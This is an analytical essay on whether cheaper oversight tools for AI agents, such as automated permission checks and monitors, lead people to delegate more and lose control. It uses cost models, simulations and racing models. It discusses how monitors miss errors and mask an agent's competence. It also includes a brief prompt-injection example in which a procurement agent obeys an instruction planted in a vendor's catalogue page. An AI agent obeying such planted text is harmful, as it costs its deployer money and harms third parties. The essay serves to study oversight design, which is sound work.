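# Do cheaper oversight tools speed up delegation to AI or preserve human control?

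## The worry and the terms it depends on

AI agents are AI systems that take actions toward a goal, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages, while a chatbot only answers. Somebody has to check what agents do, and companies and researchers have built tools to make this faster. These include programs that approve or block an agent's actions, monitors that scan its work for signs of trouble, and interfaces that help a person review it more quickly. The tools are meant to keep people in control. But since at least 2020, people have worried that they also make agents look safe enough to use more widely, which could leave people with less control than before and speed up AI research.

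A software developer might use a coding agent that waits for her to approve each command. Then its maker adds an automated check, a program or model that reviews the agent's actions in her place or ahead of her. The check lets safe commands through and blocks risky ones, and she stops approving commands herself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes this kind of switch in the company's coding agent.

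Each command may now be less likely to do damage, if the check is more careful than she was at the end of a long afternoon. She may also be giving the agent more work, because she can start a job and leave, and she may have less control over the result, since she no longer sees most of what happens. Even if the check makes every command safer, that doesn't settle how much work she now hands over or how much of it she could change.

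### Delegation, oversight and control

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as transferring to a system the authority to carry out a task. The definition in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also includes assigning responsibility for the outcome. For most purposes, it is enough to define delegation as letting an agent decide or act where a person did so before. It can grow through more tasks, longer runs, higher stakes or broader access.

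Delegation can increase even when the number of delegated tasks stays the same. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) writes delegation as α(x,t), the fraction, between 0 and 1, of task class x that the system is allowed to handle during the interval t. This works well in a model if the task classes are narrow. With a broad class such as "coding", a developer whose agent already writes all her code is at α = 1, but she still delegates more when she lets it run overnight or gives it credentials for the production database.

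Oversight means observing what an agent does, judging it, and being able to stop or correct it. An automated check does all of that. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as supervision by at least one natural person, typically one with authority to influence the system. By that definition, the developer's agent may get more oversight after the switch but less human oversight.

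Oversight cost is the time, money, delay and attention that go into checking one action or task. Attention counts even when no one is charged for it. *Minimal Oversight* gives the example of a code reviewer who rechecks a reliable module and has less attention left for the fragile one. Tools can reduce oversight cost in two ways. A clear summary of fifty file edits helps a developer review them faster, and she still decides whether to approve them. A classifier that approves the edits saves more of her time by removing her from the decision. People call both of these cheaper oversight, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on control.

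Effective human control exists when people can notice a consequential action, understand it and change its outcome in time. This is a demanding standard. Sterz and colleagues break it into conditions on the person doing the overseeing:

- causal power, meaning some action of hers would make a real difference;
- epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the risk and about the remedy;
- self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive;
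- fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk.

A stop button that does not work, which they call a "pseudo-option", fails on causal power. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles can fail on self-control, because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Approving every command by hand can fail in the same way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and they describe approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. So the developer may have had less control at the start than a reader of her approval log would assume.

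She may also keep more control after the switch than it first appears. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes how people move from operator to supervisor. The more of a process they automate, the less they can monitor without defeating the point of automating it, so their role shifts to what comes before and after the run. The developer can still set limits in advance and inspect the finished work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer an encouraging analogy: higher-level programming languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend, although they no longer write the low-level instructions. The analogy is good up to a point, but compilers rarely make mistakes, and a programmer tells a compiler exactly what she wants. An agent works from vague instructions and decides the rest itself, and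 the developer would most want a say in those decisions.

### Harm per action, total harm and the power to change decisions

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the outcomes differ. Suppose the developer's agent takes 200 actions a day while she approves them by hand, and 1,200 once the automated check lets her leave it running.

| | Approval by hand | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
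| Actions per day | 200 | 1,200 |
| Harmful actions per 1,000 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Harmful actions per day | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Consequential decisions per day | 10 | 60 |
| Decisions she could still change | 4 | 6 |
| Share she could still change | 40% | 10% |

Harm per action falls to a quarter of its earlier level, but total harm rises by half because activity grew sixfold. If activity had only tripled, total harm would have fallen to 0.3 harmful actions a day, but she would still have had less say over decisions. With 30 consequential decisions and attention for six, she could change 20 percent of them, half the share she started with. A tool can therefore reduce both total harm and people's say over decisions, and an evaluation that counts only accidents will miss the second effect.

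The last row depends on how much one person can take in. In management research, the span of control is the number of workers one manager can manage well. Tomašev and colleagues similarly ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The row could also show the opposite result. If approval fatigue had left the developer unable to change any of the ten decisions, a check that stopped the agent and showed her the most serious ones would raise her share.

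The share of consequential decisions that people can still change is the hardest of the three outcomes to measure. The amount of AI use can't substitute for it because, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, people who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost power in any sense that matters. The figures that companies publish don't settle it either. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have reported on productivity, the use of agents in research and human intervention, but no metric measures whether staff understand the work.

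### The worry in four premises

1. The cost of oversight limits how much people delegate.
2. Cheaper oversight therefore leads them to delegate more.
3. The added delegation can cost more human control than the tool provides.
4. Wider delegation speeds up AI capability.

In an everyday version of Premise 1, an agent asks for permission before every command, so nobody can start a large job and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* sets out to remove this drawback. Tomašev and colleagues give an economic version, in which the overhead of monitoring and negotiating with whoever does the work can make a human worker cheaper than an AI agent on high-consequence tasks. But the premise can easily fail in a particular case. If agents are not yet good enough for a task, or if nobody was checking them anyway, cheaper oversight removes no obstacle.

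Premise 2 could hold without anyone being reckless. People could take on more risk because a safety measure has made each unit of activity safer, which is called risk compensation, or they could buy more supervised agent work because it has become cheaper. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how AI could threaten human survival, contains an early statement of the premise. It warns that better methods for delegating to powerful AI systems might make competing developers more willing to deploy them, and that methods that work on weaker systems could create a false sense of security about stronger ones. It also distinguishes the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. An advance can help all later safety research and still do harm if it prompts a release before other necessary work is ready.

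The word "can" in premise 3 matters because the argument doesn't require every oversight tool to backfire. Chan and colleagues define oversight demand as the amount of oversight a process needs, and the oversight gap as the difference between that demand and the oversight people actually achieve. A good tool increases oversight capacity, the ability to oversee. More delegation increases demand because there are more actions to review, and perhaps more consequential ones. An organisation may also leave capacity unused because of cost or neglect. Whether the gap widens depends on how much demand grows relative to the oversight achieved, which will differ between tools and between deployers.

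Premise 4 applies to far fewer organisations. A shop that lets agents rewrite its product pages does little for AI research, but an AI company that lets them write training code and run experiments may advance it a great deal. Chan and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems produce software improvements that yield more capable AI systems, which then produce further improvements. Limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting agents into real workflows could slow the loop. Safety research might speed up as well, although Chan and colleagues suspect that it is harder to accelerate because its progress is harder to measure. They also note that if agents take over routine work, researchers could spend the time saved on oversight or on advancing capabilities.

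The worry does not depend on premises 3 and 4 both being true. A tool might give an AI company better day-to-day control of its agents and still cause more dangerous systems to arrive a year earlier. A hospital might lose control over its own decisions with no effect on AI progress.

### The opposing argument

If careful human review stays expensive, a company that keeps it moves more slowly than a rival that drops it, and ARCHES describes how such races give developers an incentive to divert resources away from safety. According to the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, keeping people in the loop causes delay because machines can act within milliseconds, while an organisation takes weeks to discuss results and decide. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations may find it harder and costlier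 to motivate people to oversee a system as it becomes more reliable. The pressure also extends beyond AI companies. *Human empowerment in an AI society* summarises the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could slowly lose control of their civilisation as the economy, the state and culture come to rely less on human participation.

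If these pressures are as strong as they look, slow human approval will disappear whatever the toolmakers do. The choice is then between quick oversight and none, and withholding the quick kind leaves the same agents doing the same work with less protection. The right comparison for the check is therefore counterfactual oversight, the oversight that would have taken place without the tool, rather than the developer's old practice of approving each command.

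Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that the value of the automated check depends on what it replaces. The check is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all permission prompts, but arguably a regression for someone who was carefully approving every action. That baseline can also change over time, because a person who reviews carefully this month might have given up by the next.

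The two arguments disagree mainly about premise 1. If people respond to expensive oversight by delegating less, a cheaper tool will lead them to delegate more. If they delegate anyway and skip the oversight, the expense protects nobody. Both surely happen. A developer working alone can turn off the prompts with a single setting. An organisation under a legal duty of human oversight, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act for high-risk systems, has less freedom to skip it and may just keep the agent out of that work. The same tool can therefore protect careless users and make careful users less careful. The balance depends on how many there are of each and on which group does the high-stakes work.

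"Cheap oversight or none" also leaves out some options. A deployer can confine an agent to an isolated environment where it can do little damage, or give it fewer permissions. Isolation takes resources to set up and removes some functions, but anyone making the opposing argument has to show that competition would eliminate these measures too.

### What would count as evidence

Formal models bear mostly on premises 1 and 2. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), for example, compares a reliable but costly human-assisted regime with autonomous AI operation, and examines how the cost of the human affects the share of time under human control. A model like this can show that the reasoning is coherent and which assumptions drive the result, but not that real managers behave like the one in the model.

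The natural evidence for premise 2 is usage records from before and after a tool is introduced. These need a comparison group because agents keep improving, so longer runs may reflect better agents rather than the tool. Older cases in which safety or supervision became easier to provide, in driving or management, can show how people tend to respond, though the analogy may not carry over.

Testing premise 3 requires harm rates and volumes from the same deployment, and experiments on whether people notice and understand what an agent is doing. Low harm rates alone would show only that each action had become safer. Testing premise 4 requires records from inside AI companies of what staff did with the time they saved, which research decisions they handed over, and whether new monitoring let them resume or expand work they would otherwise have held back. Chan and colleagues propose several such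 measures, including surveys of AI use in high-stakes decisions and lists of the actions agents may take without human approval.

The opposing argument needs evidence about what people do without a cheap oversight tool. Evidence that they mostly skip the checks and proceed would support it considerably, while evidence that they mostly keep the agent under tight limits would strengthen the case for premise 1.

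## What cheaper checking does to one deployer's choices: cost models

A deployer that pays for every review has a reason to skip some, and several models describe that choice for a single organisation with no rivals. They test premises 1 and 2 under favourable conditions, because the deployer knows its costs and picks the cheapest arrangement. If cheaper review raised total harm even under these conditions, the case for worrying would be very strong. In the simplest model, cheaper review usually lowers total harm, so the question is which assumptions must fail for that to change.

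### How much to leave unreviewed

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, put the choice into one equation. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that go ahead without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm of one unreviewed action before any spread. The last ingredient, b, measures how fast errors spread. The expected cost per action is then:

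T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + ba)

The first term is the cost of review and the second is the harm. The harm grows faster than a because an unreviewed error can feed into later actions that nobody reviews either. The book's example is a procurement agent that reads a vendor's catalogue page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then buys at 20 percent above the market price forty times before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the same page would have placed one bad order.

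To find the a that minimizes T, differentiate T and set the result to zero. This gives −c + h + 2bha = 0, so a = (c − h)/(2bh). The deployer keeps dropping reviews until the money saved by dropping one more equals the harm that would let in, including the harm from errors that spread. If h is at least as large as c, the deployer reviews everything. If c is larger than h(1 + 2b), it reviews nothing. If errors do not spread (b = 0), the deployer reviews everything when h exceeds c and nothing when c exceeds h.

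According to the paper, this model is conceptual and nobody has estimated its parameters. It can show which way a deployer would move and what that depends on, but it can't forecast what any real deployer will do.

### Halving the cost of review

The book's low-stakes agent has c = 1, h = 0.3 and b = 1.5. (The book describes the harm, h, as a third of the review cost, c, but its reported optimum requires h = 0.3.) Suppose a new tool halves the review cost to 0.5. The book doesn't work through this case, so the figures below are an illustration based on its equation.

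| | Review costs 1 | Review costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions unreviewed | 78% | 22% |
| Review spending per action | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Harm per action | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Total cost per action | 0.73 | 0.48 |

When review gets cheaper, the deployer buys so much more of it that spending on review per action rises. At the optimum, harm per action is (c² − h²)/(4bh), so the ratio of old harm per action to new is 0.91/0.16, or about 5.7, for any b. Total harm rises only if the number of actions grows by more than that factor.

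The equation doesn't include volume, so growth in use has to be estimated separately. Cost per action falls by about a third, and a cheaper agent will attract more work. The amount depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use grows for each 1 percent fall in cost. At an elasticity of 1, volume grows by about half and total harm still falls by 73 percent. At an elasticity of 2, volume more than doubles and total harm falls by 59 percent. Total harm returns to its old level at an elasticity of about 4.1. That is a very strong response, though it might occur if an agent spreads from a handful of tasks to most of an organisation's work. If review gets only 10 percent cheaper, the required elasticity rises to about 6, because a deployer who was skipping most reviews saves little on each action.

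Cheaper review lowers the share of actions that go unreviewed but can still lead the deployer to delegate more tasks. A task worth 0.6 per action to the deployer loses money when the agent costs 0.73 per action and makes money when it costs 0.48. Once volume has grown 3.5 times, the number of unreviewed actions is back at its old level, while total harm returns to its old level only at a much higher volume. This gap depends on the equation's assumption that the spread of errors depends on the share of actions that go unreviewed. If spread depends on the number of unreviewed actions instead, which seems at least as natural for forty bad orders in a row, total harm also returns to its old level at 3.5 times the volume, unless the deployer tightens review as the work grows.

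The result differs for high-stakes agents, where h exceeds c from the start and the deployer already reviews everything. Cheaper review leaves the unreviewed share at zero, so its only effects are lower costs and more delegated work. The tool is therefore most likely to speed up delegation among these careful users.

Using this model to support the worry has a further problem. A deployer who bears all the harm takes on an extra task only if the task is worth more than its full cost, harm included. Total harm might rise, but the deployer would have knowingly accepted it for something it valued more. For the rise to be a mistake, either somebody else must bear part of the harm or the deployer must misjudge it. Darapaneni and colleagues call harm borne by others the externality of action. The rival vendor loses sales, and workers bear some of the risk if the parts are safety-critical, though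 none of them agreed to the delegation. A deployer who ignores their losses will review too little whatever review costs, and will expand too far when it gets cheaper.

### Checks that miss things

The equation also treats every reviewed action as harmless, which no reviewer can guarantee. Call the share of dangerous actions that pass review the miss rate. For a deployer who reviews everything both before and after adopting a tool, harm per action is proportional to the miss rate, so:

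break-even volume = old miss rate ÷ new miss rate

If the old review missed 20 percent of dangerous actions and the new check misses 5 percent, activity can grow fourfold before total harm returns to its old level. If the old review missed 10 percent and the new check misses 15 percent, harm rises unless the deployer cuts activity by at least a third. Usage records from coding agents provide some measured miss rates, but the old review's miss rate is harder to establish. If a person was approving everything unread, that rate was close to 100 percent, and with a check that misses 5 percent, activity can grow about twentyfold before harm returns to its old level.

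The ratio holds only if the agent attempts dangerous actions as often as before and those actions do as much damage. That is doubtful, since cheaper review encourages a deployer to delegate work it had held back, perhaps because the work was risky. If the average action becomes twice as dangerous, the break-even volume halves.

Missed errors also weaken the result in the worked example. Suppose the old review caught everything, while the half-price check misses a fifth of the dangerous actions it examines, and the missed errors do not spread. The deployer now leaves 29 percent of actions unreviewed, harm per action falls only to 0.17, and the break-even volume drops from 5.7 to 3.0. The elasticity needed to cancel the benefit falls from 4.1 to 3.3, which is still a strong response but closer to what we might see with a fast-growing technology.

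### When a machine does the reviewing

At a break-even volume of 5.7, the deployer in the original example would carry out about twenty times as many reviews as before, and few organisations could find enough people to do them. Darapaneni and colleagues add this limit to their model as a cap on how many actions the deployer can review. A deployer that hits the cap must buy more capacity or accept more harm. In practice the extra capacity will mostly be software, so an action could count as reviewed without a person having seen it.

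Reviews by a person and reviews by a program count the same in the equation, but the difference matters a lot for human control. Suppose a person used to review 22 percent of the agent's actions. After the change, a program reviews 78 percent and passes 2 percent of those on to her, so she sees fewer than 2 in every 100 actions. In the equation, the share of reviewed actions has more than tripled.

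Whether she has lost control depends on which actions reach her. A program that forwards the important ones could give her more say, but one that checks only for destructive commands might never forward a design choice she would have wanted to make herself.

There is a good economic case for this kind of sorting. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, study contracts in which a cheap, coarse check comes first and triggers a costly evaluation only in some cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, find that the best policy automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Once the confident cases are automated, showing people the prediction for the rest adds almost nothing. But sorting by confidence lets through any action the AI is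 confidently wrong about. It also sends people the hard cases, which may not be the consequential ones.

Darapaneni and colleagues point out that in a chain of agents the monitor is often another agent, which also needs monitoring. In their illustration, each handoff loses 3 percent of the user's intent, so 14 percent is lost after five handoffs and 26 percent after ten. As a remedy, they require at least one point in the chain to verify against an independent source.

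### Corrections that hide how good the agent is

The analysis so far assumes that the deployer knows h. In practice, the deployer has to estimate the agent's reliability from results, and an oversight tool changes those results. *Minimal Oversight* calls this problem masking. Suppose an agent gets 67 percent of its outputs right and a reviewer, human or machine, catches 70 percent of its errors. The delivered work is then 90 percent right, and anyone who judges the agent by that work will overestimate its competence by about 35 percent.

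The same arithmetic makes a decline in the agent's performance hard to see. If the agent's own success rate fell by ten percentage points, delivered quality would fall by only three, because the reviewer would catch most of the extra errors. A manager watching only delivered quality could easily mistake that drop for noise and keep expanding the agent's permissions.

This is one way premise 2 could hold without anyone being careless. In simulations for *Minimal Oversight*, policies that set an agent's authority only by the quality of its work after correction gave it 36 percent too much authority. The paper also reconstructs a software-delivery workflow of 2,400 items, in which the AI reviewer was the stage with the worst masking, scoring 62 percent before correction and 90 percent after. The remedy is to record results before and after correction at each handoff. The corrected result is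 easy to log, but getting the uncorrected one requires somebody to set aside a sample before the reviewer touches it or to run a separate test.

If a deployer gives an agent more work because of a masked record, quality can soon fall below target when review capacity is fixed. In another of the paper's calculations, the agent is right 55 percent of the time, the reviewer catches 65 percent of the errors in what she reads, and the target is 80 percent correct. She has to read at least 85 percent of the output to meet that target. Even if she was reading all of it before the expansion, the deployer could add only about 17 percent more work before quality fell below the target.

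These are simulations in which the catch rate never changes and agents don't adapt to the reviewer, so the 36 percent is not an estimate for any real organisation. The underlying problem also appears in other theoretical work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan, which shows that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because of bias in what they verify and too little exploration.

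### When incidents come in clusters

The cost equation averages the spread of errors over all actions, so it can't be used to decide when to check more closely. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* models that timing. A single project switches between human-directed work, in which the person also chooses how hard to check, and AI work with only a small automatic safeguard. Each incident raises the rate of further incidents by an amount that fades over time, a pattern known as a Hawkes process. Checking weakens this effect but can't prevent incidents that arise on their own.

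There is some evidence that agents' errors do cluster. In both logs of coding agents and a benchmark of multi-step tasks, knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory, and the held-out coding sessions contained only 52 incidents. The analysis did not test the model's assumption that human checking breaks up the clusters.

The researchers then trained a policy in simulation to decide when to switch modes. They scored it on project quality minus the costs of operation, risk and handoffs. The scores are negative, so closer to zero is better.

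| | Project starts under AI | Project starts under a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI throughout | −98.1 | n/a |
| Person throughout | n/a | −96.0 |
| Learned switching | −93.6 | −94.7 |

Keeping a person in charge throughout produced the steadiest projects and the best final quality, but had the highest operating cost. Leaving the AI in charge had the lowest operating cost, but produced the least steady projects and the worst final quality. The mixed policy got the best combined score by bringing in the person after incidents and returning work to the AI after a period without them.

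The results for different costs bear more directly on the worry. On projects that started under AI, lowering the fixed cost of human operation from 1.25 to 0.75 times its baseline raised the person's share of the time from 14 to 76 percent and reduced incidents from 6.2 to about 5.1 per project. Cheaper oversight led to less delegation here because human operation itself became cheaper.

Incidents per project fell by less than a fifth, though, so 23 percent more projects would cancel the gain, compared with 470 percent more in the first worked example. The threshold is lower here because checking can prevent less of the harm. With the simulation's settings, about 4.8 incidents per project occur no matter how much checking is done. The model follows only one project, so it can't show whether the number of projects would grow.

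A tool that makes the AI safer when it works alone might instead reduce human time. The simulations did not include such a tool, but one version halved the strength with which one incident sets off others, roughly the effect of a monitor that catches follow-on errors. On projects that started under AI, the person's share of the time fell from 46 percent to less than 1 percent. Incidents rose slightly, from 5.4 to 5.6 per project, and final quality dropped. The policy still scored much better overall because it avoided most of the cost of the person and the risk penalty had shrunk.

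This looks like risk compensation, though it came from an optimising program with no psychology. The rise in incidents is small, and the reported uncertainty leaves out differences between training runs, so the collapse in human time is the more secure finding. Even the protective results depend on the supervisor seeing incidents promptly, because trouble can build up during a delay before anyone takes over.

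### Paying people to stay alert

In all these models, a deployer can buy human attention at a known price. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, discussed earlier, argue that this price depends on how good the AI is. As a simplified example, suppose careful checking takes a reviewer 1 unit of effort per task and catches every error. Her employer can't see whether she checks, so it pays her a bonus whenever the final output is correct. If the AI errs on 10 percent of tasks, checking raises her chance of the bonus by only 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be worth at least 10 units of effort to motivate her. If the AI errs on 1 percent, the bonus must be worth at least 100, and the firm would pay it on nearly every task, including all those the AI got right. The payment in Bastani and Cachon's model is also inversely proportional to the AI's error rate.

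An automated check that runs before a person reviews the work can therefore make her oversight more expensive. If the check removes nine-tenths of the errors, the bonus needed to keep her attentive rises tenfold. A check that sends her only suspicious actions makes her oversight less expensive, because errors are then common in what she reads. If 30 percent of the actions in her queue are wrong, a bonus of about 3.3 is enough. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* draws a similar lesson from the research, that oversight costs less when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can tell where to look.

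The result does not always point towards more delegation. The same summary lists three ways a rational firm might respond: limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 model with a similar range of outcomes. In that model, people "fall asleep at the wheel" when an AI often makes the decisions. To preserve people's effort, an organisation may keep decisions in human hands or even hold back investment in the AI's reliability.

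How firms pay reviewers also matters. In the simplified calculation, a reviewer who earned the bonus only for catching a genuine error would cost the firm 1 unit per task on average, however rare the errors were. This would require the firm to tell genuine catches from false alarms, and the reviewer to tolerate long stretches without pay. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon concludes that firms need to design incentives as well as tools.

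Reviewers also differ in ability. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to put into verifying the output. In the model, near certain thresholds, an arbitrarily small difference in how well two workers can verify leads to sharply different behaviour. A tool that makes checking slightly easier could therefore sharply change how a few people work while leaving most people's habits the same, and an average across users would hide this.

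A deployer can't pay for competent checking if its people have lost the skill to check. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people learn from the cases where the AI fails and lose skill when they don't handle cases themselves. The share of cases they must handle to stay competent is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the rate at which they learn and γ the rate at which skill fades. If learning and fading are equally fast, people must handle 91 percent of cases when the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and 99 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time. The paper concludes that a radiology department would need its radiologists to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive machine input. The required share is lower if people also learn from checking correct outputs, but it still rises as the AI improves unless they learn as much from those checks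 as from diagnosing failures.

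## What cheaper safety does among competing developers: game models

The cost models describe a deployer with no rivals and treat growth in use as an outside input. In game models, developers choose how fast to move, and several of these models include a competitor who also chooses. "Safety" in these models means anything that makes disaster less likely at a given speed, so a good monitor for AI agents counts. "Speed" can mean how capable a system is, how widely its developer deploys it, or how soon the next one arrives.

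These models test premise 2 and the part of premise 3 that concerns total harm. They don't measure how many decisions people can still change, so a tool could do well in all the models and yet reduce human control.

### Two ways to lose a safety gain

If outside researchers give a developer a better monitor for its agents, the developer might do less safety work of its own, for example by shrinking its monitoring team. This is called crowding out. Or it might keep the team and give the agents riskier jobs, which is called risk compensation. These responses call for different remedies, since a rule setting a minimum size for the monitoring team would prevent this kind of crowding out but not risk compensation.

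Whether crowding out or risk compensation can happen depends on who moves first. If the developer fixes its own safety work and speed before outsiders contribute, neither can happen, and the outsiders' work has its full intended effect. People who choose a career in safety research often seem to picture it this way. If the outsiders move first, the developer can respond by cutting its own safety work (crowding out), speeding up (risk compensation), or both. In a third game, the developer can choose only its speed, so crowding out is impossible and any lost safety gain must be due to risk compensation.

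Real developers fall between the first game and the other two because they respond with a delay. A new monitor lowers risk until the developer changes its plans, which might take a month or as long as two years. A study that ends before then will overestimate the monitor's lasting effect on risk.

### One developer choosing its speed

An example with invented numbers shows how much risk compensation can do by itself. A developer picks a speed c between 0 and 1. The probability of disaster is p = c/S, where S is the level of safety, so doubling S halves the risk at any given speed. The developer gains c if all goes well and loses D if disaster strikes, which makes its expected payoff:

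(1 − p)c − pD

Substituting c/S for p, differentiating with respect to c and setting the result to zero gives c = (S − D)/2, up to the limit of 1. With D = 1, the results are:

| Safety level S | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed chosen | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk of disaster | 0% | 25% | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| Developer's expected payoff | 0 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

When safety rises from 2 to 3, the developer doubles its speed to 1, and the risk of disaster rises from 25 to 33 percent. The developer could have kept the risk at 25 percent by raising its speed only to 0.75, but it does better at 1. Because 1 is the maximum speed, further safety gains reduce the risk, to 25 percent at S = 4 and 17 percent at S = 6.

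The developer gains at every step, because it could always keep its old speed and enjoy the lower risk, and it speeds up only when that is better still. Bystanders who would suffer from the disaster but get nothing from the speed are worse off at S = 3 than at S = 2. They are better off at S = 6, though they were safest at S = 1, when the technology was too dangerous for the developer to use.

If the developer had no concern about disaster (D = 0), it would choose a risk of 50 percent at every safety level up to 2, fully offsetting safety gains by going faster until it reached top speed. With D = 1, it takes less risk at every safety level below 3, but safety gains increase that risk because it starts from a near standstill and has more room to speed up. This fits the finding from the cost models that cheaper review most easily speeds up delegation among careful users.

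The result in this example depends on each extra unit of speed being worth as much to the developer as the last, up to the limit, and on the safety gain applying at every speed. Suppose instead that a new tool halves the risk only at speeds up to 0.5, as a monitor might if it works on today's agents but fails on more capable ones. Starting from S = 2, the developer stays at a speed of 0.5 and the risk falls to 12.5 percent. So a tool that makes existing uses safer, but not the next step, is less likely to backfire.

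That holds only if the developer knows where the tool stops working. If it wrongly believes that a worthless tool has raised safety from 2 to 3, it doubles its speed and the true risk becomes 50 percent. Its expected payoff then falls from 0.13 to zero, so it loses along with everyone else.

The example fits AI companies to the extent that fear of disaster slows them down. A company already moving as fast as its chips, staff and money allow is at the right-hand end of the table, where better safety simply helps.

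### Competition and the limit on performance

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model around this limit. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of it. Modeling Cooperation, which implemented the tool, explains the model with a curve showing the best performance available at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system, provided it avoids disaster. A safety breakthrough lifts the curve, so the same system becomes safer. But the breakthrough also makes a riskier, more capable system worth building, and companies that want to beat their rivals will move towards it, which in some cases cancels the whole safety gain.

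The model also has a performance boundary, a level beyond which further performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that don't care much about safety are already at the boundary, so a breakthrough can't lead them to raise performance further, and risk falls. Cautious companies operate well below the boundary, and small breakthroughs may only move them closer to it. In one of the group's plots, total safety stays flat as safety gets cheaper until companies reach the boundary, then rises.

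In Modeling Cooperation's model, a safety breakthrough can raise total risk, but only if it works at all levels of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the competition. The group considers this highly unlikely in practice. The same caution applies to the speed example, where the safety gain also works at every speed. However, the model holds the boundary fixed, and safety work might push it outwards by helping researchers develop new technology. Some risk compensation would then return, even for companies that are going as fast as they can.

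AI companies seem to be at the boundary for most products, so safety gains there should mostly reduce risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. This suggests that they were moving faster than they would have liked, and that fear of falling behind mattered more than fear of disaster. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure, since a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to one that doesn't. The most capable systems may be different, because companies paused some training over safety concerns in 2026. If a company is holding work back until its monitoring improves, better monitoring will allow that work to go ahead. Failures in these systems could also do the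 most damage, so risk compensation could matter a great deal even if it is rare.

### Rivals who fear losing

The stakes of losing are higher for states. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that each decide whether to deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. They find that if the rivals are not deploying the riskiest versions of the technology, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those versions safer. Restraint drives the result here too, because safety work can lead states to use a weapon they had considered too dangerous.

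A developer that is hostile to its rival has less restraint to lose when safety improves. In the speed example, D is how much worse a disaster is than standing still. If standing still means that a hated rival wins, the difference is smaller. Suppose D falls from 1 to 0.5. At S = 2, the developer now runs a 37.5 percent risk of disaster instead of 25 percent, but raising safety to 3 lowers the risk to 33 percent, whereas with D = 1 it increased the risk. Hostility makes the situation more dangerous to begin with, but also makes safety work more likely to help.

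The state that is behind can be more dangerous than the leader. Stafford and colleagues find that if the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard isn't far behind, the laggard will cut corners to try to take the lead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, it leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) puts people in a simplified race and finds that those who are losing are also tempted to cut corners. A safety tool may therefore do more good if it goes to a desperate laggard rather than a cautious leader.

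The model was written for governments and weapons, and it fits AI companies less well. A company that falls behind a rival laboratory loses money and influence, which is much less serious than losing a war. By that measure, commercial rivals are only moderately hostile, and at that level restraint is more common and a safety gain is more likely to be offset. The model fits better if company leaders come to see a rival's victory, or another country's, as a catastrophe in itself.

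### Lower risk today or faster progress in safety

In the models so far, safety is a level that someone raises once. Based on two recent models, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh suggest that it matters whether a tool makes today's systems less dangerous or speeds up progress in safety.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each keep developing until they choose to stop permanently. Only the frontier firm's development creates danger, and a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither develops beyond the point where the chance of disaster from one more unit of development (the hazard rate) equals the percentage gain in profit from that unit. A tool that lowers the hazard rate allows more development before this point is reached.

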